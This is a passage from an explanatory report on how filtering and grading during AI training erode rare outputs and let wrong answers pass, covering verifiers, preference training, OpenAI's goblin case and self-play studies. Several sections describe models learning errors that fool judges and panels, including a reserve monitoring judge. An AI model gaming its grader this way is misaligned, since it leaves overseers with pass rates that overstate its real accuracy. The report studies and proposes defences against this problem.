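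Out of 1,000 messages, it keeps 30 of the 50 second-language messages and 855 of the 950 others. The second-language share of the training data is then 30/885, or 3.4%. In general,

new share = old share × (acceptance rate of the kind / average acceptance rate)

If each new model reproduces the shares in its training data and the same grader screens its messages, the ratio of second-language messages to others falls to two thirds (60/90) of its previous value in every round.

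| Rounds of filtering | Second-language share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 3.4% |
| 3 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.09% |

A larger sample does not slow the filter's removal of second-language messages. The filter takes 1.6 percentage points off their share in the first round, whether the set has 1,000 messages or a million. Drift typically moves a 5% share by about 0.7 points in either direction with 1,000 messages, and by only 0.02 points with a million. Sample size matters more in later rounds. After ten rounds, a set of 1,000 contains fewer than one second-language message on average, so drift can easily remove the last one, while a set of a million still contains about 900.

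This can happen even when the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose the model writes repair questions and their answers, and is right on 60% of the questions about an old heater and 90% of the others. A perfect grader would accept those same proportions, so the old heater's share of the training data would shrink just as fast. If the firm instead asks the same real questions in every round, old-heater questions start each round at 5% and the loss doesn't compound in this way.

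### Rewards with a penalty on distance

In reinforcement learning, the score adjusts the probabilities directly. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets how much that distance costs. If training finds the best possible model under this rule, then for each output

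new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward/β)

Suppose second-language messages get a reward of 0.6 and all others get 0.9. The second-language share ends at 1.9% with β at 0.3, and at 0.26% with β at 0.1. Further training does not lower the share as long as developers keep measuring the distance from the original model. If they instead restart from the trained model each round and measure the distance from that, t rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by t.

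The penalty preserves the relative frequency of outputs with equal rewards. If the starting model gave one correct answer nine times as often as another, the trained model does too. Every output the starting model could produce keeps some probability, although it may be tiny. The penalty can't restore an output that the starting model never produced, and it reduces but doesn't prevent the loss of lower-scoring kinds of output.

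Without the penalty, a model that gives the same top-scoring answer every time scores as well as one that varies between several. Some developers leave the penalty out. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, a family of open language models, did not use one.

### Retraining on what a curator picks

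Many image generators offer several pictures for each request, and the user picks one. The picked pictures can end up in the training data of later models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens if this continues. In the paper's setup, the user sees K outputs and picks one, with each output's probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the user's score for it. The next model trains only on the picks.

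With K candidates per request, a single round can multiply an output's share by at most K. The average of exp(r) rises in every round by an amount that grows with its variance, and it stops rising only when all remaining outputs have the same score. In the long run, the model produces only outputs with the highest score that the first model could reach, and it loses all others, even those that users liked almost as much. If several outputs tie for that score, they all remain, in their original proportions to one another.

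For very large K, t rounds of picking are equivalent to one run of reinforcement learning with β = 1/t. The filter in the heater example follows the same rule if the reward is the logarithm of the acceptance rate. The result assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit any distribution exactly, so it doesn't account for drift or fitting errors.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows the same tendency on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The experiment simulated a preference for airplanes, and the generator produced more and more of them as retraining continued.

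People's tastes may also change as they see more generated pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that when this happens, training only on picked outputs leads to a single dominant output, and that an early advantage decides which one.

If a fixed fraction of each training set is unfiltered real data, each kind of example keeps at least that fraction of its real share. A training set that is half real therefore contains at least 2.5% second-language messages. Their share actually settles at about 3.8%, where the filter and the fresh real data balance, or at about 1.3% if only a tenth of the data is real. Wei, Xie and colleagues likewise find that enough reference data leads to one stable outcome, whichever output started ahead.

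Including the original messages only once, without adding new real ones, protects less well. If the firm adds an equal batch of filtered messages in every round and trains on everything, the second-language share falls to about 2.5% after ten rounds and 1.2% after 100, and it keeps falling roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of rounds. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove a similar result for bell curves. Accumulated data would otherwise keep the variance stable, but if a filter always favours samples near one target, the variance shrinks to zero at a power-law rate even though the original data stays in the pool.

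### Retraining on what a verifier accepts

A verifier should be a safer filter than a preference score because it checks whether an output is correct, not whether someone likes it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied filtering with a verifier in linear regression in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. Their verifier has its own estimate of the true weights and accepts an example only if its label is close enough to the value that estimate predicts. The model generates labels, the verifier filters them, and the next model trains on the examples that remain.

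Filtering reduces the random error in the model's weights but pulls them towards the verifier's estimate. Suppose the true cost of a repair is 100 euros, the verifier's estimate is 110 and the first model predicts 80. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's estimate, the next predictions are 95, 102.50, 106.25 and so on, approaching 110. The error falls from 20 euros to 2.50 in two rounds, then rises towards 10.

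Yi and colleagues prove that, if the number of verified samples grows without limit, the model converges to the verifier's estimate regardless of where it started. A stricter verifier only speeds up this convergence. The final model can still be much better than the first, as in this example, but it is no more accurate than the verifier. A firm that measures the error for only two rounds would see it fall steadily and might expect it to keep falling.

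Another test of the process used handwritten digits. A generator trained on 500 real images produced new ones, and a verifier trained on 60,000 real images picked the best 10% of the new images of each digit. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, the gains stopped early or reversed, and without any verifier the images deteriorated badly.

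Yi and colleagues chose the best images separately for each digit because the easy digits would otherwise have dominated the data. Even so, they attribute part of the remaining gap to the verifier too often rejecting kinds of images that are hard to generate. Their theory can't show this loss because it assumes that the same number of examples survives the filter in every direction of the input space.

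The verifier in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) uses the true weights to accept any generated label within δ of the true value. When the starting model's errors are larger than the random noise added to its labels, most accepted examples are ones the model already predicted well, so even a perfect verifier leaves few examples of the inputs the model most needs to learn.

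More noise in the generated labels can help, up to a point, because some noisy labels land closer to the truth than the starting model's prediction, and the verifier keeps those. Without noise, retraining would only copy the starting model. If retraining updates all the weights and δ is smaller than the noise level σ, the squared error inherited from the starting model is multiplied by a factor on the order of (δ/σ)⁴. With a strict enough threshold, this part of the error shrinks geometrically over repeated rounds.

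A stricter threshold also leaves fewer examples. When retraining updates only some of the weights, as many low-compute fine-tuning methods do, tightening the threshold lowers the error at first and then raises it.

### When filtering helps the tail

The selection formula implies that a filter increases the share of a rare kind exactly when the grader accepts that kind more often than average. This can happen if the filter mainly removes nonsense. For example, if the firm's model garbles messages about ordinary heaters more often than messages about brown plugs, a grader that rejects garbled text raises the share of messages about brown plugs.

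Otherwise, developers have to design the filter to protect rare kinds of output. They can set a quota for each kind, as Yi and colleagues did for digits, but this protects only the kinds that developers have thought to list. They can also reward rarity directly. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which selects responses that are both rare and good to use in preference training. Such a method needs a reliable measure of quality, because many rare responses are rare because they are wrong.

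Which outputs are kept also depends on the data they are compared with. A hospital that keeps only generated records resembling those of its own patients will discard accurate records of diseases it has never treated. Qiao and colleagues propose that several institutions compute a shared reference distribution without exchanging their raw records. In their experiments, filtering against this distribution lost less variety than filtering against each institution's own data.

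In Riis's study of text ecosystems, patterns longer than a model's context gradually disappear from the public record if people and models publish text that merely reflects what is already common. Such patterns can persist indefinitely if publication rewards quality, correctness or novelty. Selection that keeps structure can still reduce variety. When Riis filtered text from a model of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction to keep only passages with well-supported continuations, the model could write for longer without falling back on shorter patterns, but its text became more repetitive. Filtering can also remove failed attempts, which a later model may need to learn how to debug a program or search for a proof.

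### Variety after preference training

Most chatbots go through *preference training*, in which a model learns from judgments about which of two responses is better. One reason it can reduce variety is *typicality bias*, a tendency of human raters to favour familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for this bias in 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct. They modelled the overall helpfulness rating as

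reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the starting model)

and estimated α at 0.57 with one language model and 0.65 with another. Raters therefore preferred the response that a model found more probable, although some of this preference may reflect clarity or other merits that a correctness rating misses.

Putting this reward into the formula for the penalty raises the starting probabilities to the power of 1 + α/β. Among equally good answers, this works like a lower sampling temperature. Suppose three equally good jokes have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and α equals β. The exponent is then 2, and squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 78%, 20% and 2%. The penalty would have preserved the original proportions if the jokes had equal rewards, but the raters' taste makes the rewards unequal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion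 in LLMs* (2026) notes that such effects persist as the preference data grows.

Preference training doesn't always cause the largest loss of variety, however. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety at each stage of training for three 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate example responses. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains it on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The third is reinforcement learning.

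| Version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 points | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 points | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The figures are percentages of the pretrained model's variety. Think's training data consisted of long worked answers from only two teacher models, which probably explains its large early loss. Instruct's training data came from a broader range of sources, and it lost more during DPO, perhaps because it had more variety left at that point. RL-Zero skipped both stages and kept nearly all its variety, but a judge model preferred its stories to the pretrained model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% for the other two.

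These results don't settle which training stage generally reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which imitation preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* likewise finds that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently reduce variety, and that some models produce more variety than the data they are meant to match.

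Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. It was 83% for a test of following precise instructions and 38% for a set of short programming problems, so most of the lost variety on the programming problems came from wrong programs.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model is used can't solve the problem alone, but they tested only one such change, suppressing the model's reasoning before its answer. *Verbalized Sampling* reports better results from asking a model for several answers and their probabilities. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two thirds of the pretrained model's variety. Much of the variety that ordinary prompts no longer bring out is therefore still in the model,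 but developers who generate training data with ordinary prompts will pass on the narrower range.

### Whether reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve

A related dispute concerns problems whose answers can be checked. Researchers measure *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a starting model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, and training raises this to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, however, the starting model has a 99.4% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can solve only one.

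According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that trained models solved more problems than their starting models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given hundreds. The starting models could solve almost every problem that their trained versions could.

One possible reason is that rare successes often go unrewarded. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and makes eight attempts, there is a 92% chance that all eight fail.

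Yang compared 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the models they started from, and divided the improvement into three parts. *Finishing* is the gain from answering before the allowed number of tokens runs out. *Reliability* is the gain from answering correctly more often when the model does finish. *Reach* is the gain from problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the corresponding losses.

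When the token limit was tight, 82% of the change came from finishing more answers within the limit. When the starting model had enough tokens, most of the gain came from solving problems more reliably. Solving problems that the starting model could not solve added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and 3.5% of these held up after more attempts or a closer reading.

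His data also gives little support to the idea that training greatly narrows a model's abilities. Starting models solved 85% of the physics problems that the trained models solved, and trained models solved 83% of those that the starting models solved. With only eight attempts per problem, much of this difference could be chance, and the test can't show what would happen with hundreds of attempts. All 20 starting models had already learned to reason at length, so the results may not apply to models that haven't.

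The clearest opposing evidence comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. With up to 256 attempts, the model solved 96.3% of the problems after reinforcement learning, compared with 85.7% before. It solved 33 problems that the starting model had not, and failed on only one that the starting model had solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

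The two results are compatible if the effect depends on how well the starting model already handles the task. *AuXSpec* cites an earlier finding that long training extends a model's range most where the starting model is weak. The number of attempts also matters, because a starting model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has only a 23% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 10%, users gain a new ability in practice, even though the starting model could already find the answer occasionally.

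### OpenAI's goblins

Selection can also make a rare kind of output common. If the firm's grader accepted 90% of second-language messages and 60% of the others, the second-language share would rise from 5% to 75% in ten rounds. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case in which a reward favoured a minor stylistic habit.

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. It used both words mostly in metaphors. The increases did not look alarming at the time, but staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

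OpenAI found that its chatbot's mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. This setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the average rate of mentions was about 78 times as high in Nerdy responses as in others. The setting's instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned these creatures.

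OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them during training. The company also reused outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also spread. Through this reuse, a rewarded habit could become more common in the model's outputs, enter the next set of fine-tuning examples and become more common again.

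OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex to suppress such mentions. Filtering by word also risks removing rare cases, since OpenAI found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

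The evidence that the reward started the habit is strong, because OpenAI compared outputs for the same tasks. OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without the reused examples, so their contribution is less certain. Even a small amount of reused text can matter, though. Hamilton and Mimno, cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, traced a stock story about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's training data.

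The goblin case shows the effect of a grader's preference growing over several models, but it does not show a rare case disappearing. OpenAI did not measure which other metaphors became less common. Users could see and complain about the goblins, but few would notice if a chatbot stopped using an expression it had rarely used.

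## Wrong answers that graders accept

Training on a grader's scores favours right answers only if the grader accepts them more often than wrong ones. A firm without an answer key sees only the *pass rate*, the share of all answers the grader accepts, and may mistake this for the student model's accuracy.

### The gap between pass rate and accuracy

The accepted answers are a mixture of right answers and false accepts, so

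pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false-reject rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-accept rate

Subtracting the accuracy from both sides gives the gap:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-accept rate − accuracy × false-reject rate

A small gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy doesn't prove that a grader is good. In the heater firm's first example, the student was right on 95% of messages, and the grader accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 2% of right ones. The gap is 0.05 × 0.20 − 0.95 × 0.02, or −0.9 percentage points. The pass rate of 94.1% is close to the true accuracy because the false accepts and false rejects roughly cancel out.

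The gap was much larger in Zhou's study, where a language model judged its own answers to school maths problems without seeing the correct ones. Before training, the model was right on 20.9% of the problems. As a judge, it accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of the right ones. The formula gives

0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507

Adding the accuracy of 0.209 gives 0.716, which is the pass rate that Zhou measured.

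Before training began, only 28% of the answers this judge accepted were right, compared with 21% of all answers, so its verdicts contained some useful information.

### Training on a model's own verdicts

Zhou used these verdicts to train the model, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them. Preference training (DPO) then made it favour answers it had accepted over those it had rejected for the same question. Researchers call this kind of loop *self-play*. Zhou measured the outcome by comparing the model's answers to 1,319 separate test questions with the correct answers, which no judge saw.

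After self-play, the judge accepted 93.8% of the answers, but only 20.2% of the answers were right. The gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy had grown from 51 to 74 percentage points. In a smaller test with five rounds of training, the acceptance rate stayed near 90% and accuracy hardly changed.

One reason may be that the model often had no right answer to learn from. If all four answers to a question are wrong, the training pair can only teach the model which wrong answers the judge prefers. The false-accept rate rose to 90.6%, so an accepted answer was hardly more likely to be right than any other. The newly accepted errors were not longer than the earlier ones, and most were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic.

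A control run used the same method but chose the preferred answers by checking them against the correct answers. The gap moved by less than one point, and accuracy rose by three. This is good evidence that the judge's verdicts, not preference training itself, caused the inflation.

The effect also depends on chance. Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs but did not rise significantly in the other two. A Llama model, which graded its own answers more strictly, showed a weaker effect.

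Selection can widen the gap without any training. In another test, a small Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, and Zhou kept the one the judge rated highest. The gap grew from 20 points for a single program to 59 points for the one selected from 16, while the share of programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The judge's instructions also had a large effect on the gap. On the same programs, a Llama judge's gap was −11 points with strict instructions and +72 points with lenient ones.

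#### Other judges accept the same errors

If the model had only learned the quirks of its own judge, another judge would catch the errors. Zhou had four other models judge the answers from before and after self-play, with these results in one training run:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Right answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 96.5% |
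| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 65.0% |

Every judge, including those from other companies, accepted more wrong answers than before. The Llama judge seems the most careful, but it also rejected 35% of the right answers, so it was little better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The 14-billion-parameter judge was the best at this, but it still accepted more than three quarters of the wrong answers.

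#### Why a small gap can hide a large one

The gap can't exceed one minus the accuracy, because no false-accept rate can exceed 100%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by requiring an answer format that left little room for reasoning. When the model could reason at length, it was right on 83.6% of a related set of problems, and the gap after self-play was only 8.6 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the model started at 89.3% accuracy and the gap was slightly negative.

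The judge may not have been much better in these cases. In a single run on the maths problems with reasoning, it still accepted 54% of wrong answers after self-play, but there were few of them.

This matters for rare cases, where a student's accuracy may be far below its average. Suppose the heater firm's student is right on 98% of ordinary messages and 20% of the 100 dangerous ones. If the judge accepts every right answer and 90% of the wrong ones, it overstates the student's accuracy by 2.5 points over all 10,000 messages and by 72 points on the dangerous ones.

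### Whether a better judge is enough

Zhou's results don't show whether a judge fails because it is weak or because the student is too strong for it. Wang quotes a claim by Kenton and colleagues that the problem gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the student. If the claim is right, developers would have to improve the judge whenever they improved the student.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the two explanations by training students of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against various judges, in 12 combinations. The judges were separate models that stayed fixed, unlike in self-play. Wang measured each judge's ability by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. He set each judge's threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of right answers.

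The smaller student started at 33% accuracy. The table shows its results with seven judges over 150 training steps. The later false-accept rate is an average over the last 50 steps.

| Judge | AUC at the start | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted later | Student's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
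| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

Better judges limited the damage, and within each family the larger judge accepted fewer errors. But size alone is a poor guide, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at 47%, 76% and 89%. With the weakest judges, the student also lost most of its initial ability, which did not happen in Zhou's experiments.

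Over all 12 combinations, the final depth of the problem correlated at −0.69 with the judge's AUC and at −0.30 with the difference in ability between judge and student. Only the first correlation is clearly different from zero. The evidence on speed is weaker. The 0.5-billion-parameter student overcame a 3-billion judge about 3.5 times as fast as the 1.5-billion student overcame a 7-billion judge, even though the difference in ability was larger in the first pair. If that difference determined the speed, the 3-billion judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7-billion one.

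This favours the view that the judge's own ability matters most, but Wang points out that 12 combinations are too few to rule out the alternative. All the models were small, and only one judge was smaller than its student. That judge solved the problems about as well as its student, so the study hardly tests a clearly weaker judge.

No combination raised the student's accuracy by more than four points. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger student gained 5.4 points, so it could have improved more than it did with the judge's reward. The smaller student showed no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers, perhaps because the training was too short.

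### Over-optimising a reward model

Researchers had studied a similar failure in reward models before language models became common judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model to score highly on one of them. The smaller model's scores kept rising, but the larger model's scores rose at first and then fell, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

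One of their methods, *best-of-n*, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score improves by about

d × (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at a KL divergence of 4, or about the best of 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the corresponding formula is d × (α − β log d).

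Random scoring errors alone can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose each score is the sum of an answer's true quality and independent noise, and that quality and noise follow bell curves with the same variance. An answer that scores two points higher is then one point better on average. The score exaggerates the improvement, but expected quality still rises with the score. Quality can fall only if some answers score highly because of errors that grow or become more common as the model moves away from its starting point.

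Larger reward models and more preference data both raised the peak, although the reward model learned little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. Like Wang's results, this suggests that the grader matters more than the size of the student, but each study compared only two student sizes.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, such as DPO. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem.

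Developers can limit the damage by stopping early, and the right point depends on how much preference data they have. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(K, log M))

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. More data helps only slowly. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take a trillion. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well, but a 70-billion-parameter reward model again stood in for people.

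### Why panels help less than expected

If one judge accepts too many wrong answers, the firm could use three and keep only the answers that all of them accept. If each judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, all three will accept only 0.8% of wrong answers (0.2³).

Now suppose that every judge accepts the same 10% of wrong answers and that the judges' other errors are independent. Each judge then accepts one in nine of the remaining wrong answers, and all three accept about one in 729. In total, all three accept 10.1% of wrong answers, more than twelve times as many as if all their errors were independent. Adding more judges doesn't help much, because they would accept the same 10%.

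A common summary of such dependence is the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. For n judges with equal error rates, correlation makes the variance of their average error 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large, so they provide as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In the example, ρ is 0.44, so three judges are worth about 1.6. However many judges the firm adds, the result stays below 1/ρ, or 2.25.

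#### How often models share errors

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. Their results include these panels:

| Panel | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
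|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six stronger models and five small open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. The predicted accuracy for a majority vote of independent judges was about 94%. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of these answers were wrong. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the prediction, even when they used the correct answers. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli included many items on which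 people disagreed.

The three recent models in Hossain and colleagues' study were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies did not help. The average correlation was 0.42 between strong models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same company.

The correlation between strong and weak models was much lower, averaging 0.07. Yet a majority vote of the three strong models was more accurate than one of the mixed panel of eleven, at 93.3% compared with 91.5%. Greater independence among judges doesn't help if they are wrong too often. However, the strong models' lead was measured on only 400 examples, and the mixed panel did better on a second dataset, about safety.

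A single correlation can't show which errors the judges share. Hossain and colleagues found that a weakness confined to a few judges can make majority decisions less reliable even as the average correlation falls. They tried two methods that give less weight to agreement between judges with similar errors, but neither worked best in every case. When they used a small set of trusted examples to choose a method for each of eight other datasets, they chose plain majority voting every time.

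#### Shared errors beyond judging

Models also share errors when they answer questions themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models tested on questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models regardless of company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also found that agreement rose with accuracy among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone.

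A judge that relies on its own knowledge will accept an answer that repeats its own mistake. Kim and colleagues showed that treating one model's answers as correct overstates the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. In a test from *Great Models Think Alike*, a large Qwen judge ranked two models in the wrong order. It marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

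*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. The share was similar in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3%, so the right answer was often outvoted. The best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

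#### Panels during training

Researchers had previously tried combining several reward models to prevent over-optimisation. Zhou cites studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues as showing that this reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Zhou's own panel combined the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges from the table above and accepted an answer only if all three did. In that training run, it accepted 43.8% of wrong answers before self-play and 55.2% after. The average over three runs rose to 65.1%. In the first run, the panel was barely stricter than the Llama judge alone, and it also rejected 36% of right answers.

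After self-play, it would have helped little if the three judges had made independent errors. All three would still have accepted 47% of wrong answers, up from 24% before self-play, based on the product of their false-accept rates. Shared errors account for the remaining false accepts. Most of the failure after self-play comes from each judge accepting so many wrong answers, so a strict panel needs judges that are reasonably accurate as well as independent.

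When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the panel's false-accept rate rose from 41% to 73%, while the student's true accuracy did not change. A larger Qwen3 judge that took no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers, 85% instead of 56%. The student had therefore learned errors that convince judges in general, so a firm that kept one judge in reserve to monitor training could have missed the problem.

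### Making the judge answer first

The remedy that worked best in Zhou's study was to have the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the student's. This reduced the false-accept rate to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the student's answer throughout. Only telling the judge to solve the problem itself and reject an answer when in doubt left the rate at 71.9%.

These two figures come from a sample of 128 questions, so 1.2% probably represents a single wrong answer. A larger test on all 1,319 questions supports the result. The judge solved each problem without seeing the student's answer, then accepted only answers that matched its own. It accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. The same Qwen3-4B model had accepted 90.6% of the wrong answers when it only scored them, even though it could solve the problems well enough to reject almost all of them.

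With this procedure, a false accept requires the judge to make the same mistake as the student:

false-accept rate = chance that the judge is also wrong × chance that both wrong answers match

The questions that the student gets wrong tend to be harder than average. If the judge also fails on 20% of them and its wrong answer matches the student's in 60% of those cases, as in Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice data, it accepts 12% of the student's wrong answers. Matches should be less common when the answer can be any number, but the judge would still accept a mistake that it shares with the student.

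Zhou also used the matching verdict as the reward in self-play. The judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers over three runs, and the pass rate no longer drifted away from actual accuracy. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the better reward prevented an inflated pass rate but did not make the student more capable.

The method requires answers that a program can compare, which rules out most essays and advice. It also requires a judge that can solve the task. In the programming test, having the judge commit to a solution first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters. The same step increased the gap from 59 to 64 points for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

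A judge that accepts only its own answer also rejects every right answer to a question it gets wrong. If its accuracy is 93%, this affects only 7% of questions overall. But if the heater firm's judge recognises only one in ten calmly worded reports of a dangerous fault, it will reject right answers about the other nine.

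## Right answers that graders reject

When a grader rejects a right answer, the effect on the student depends on how else it can earn a reward. The student may be able to give the same answer in a form the grader accepts. If it can't, its right answers earn no reward, so training doesn't reinforce them. If declining to answer earns some reward, the student can learn to decline questions it would have got right.

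### When the student can only answer

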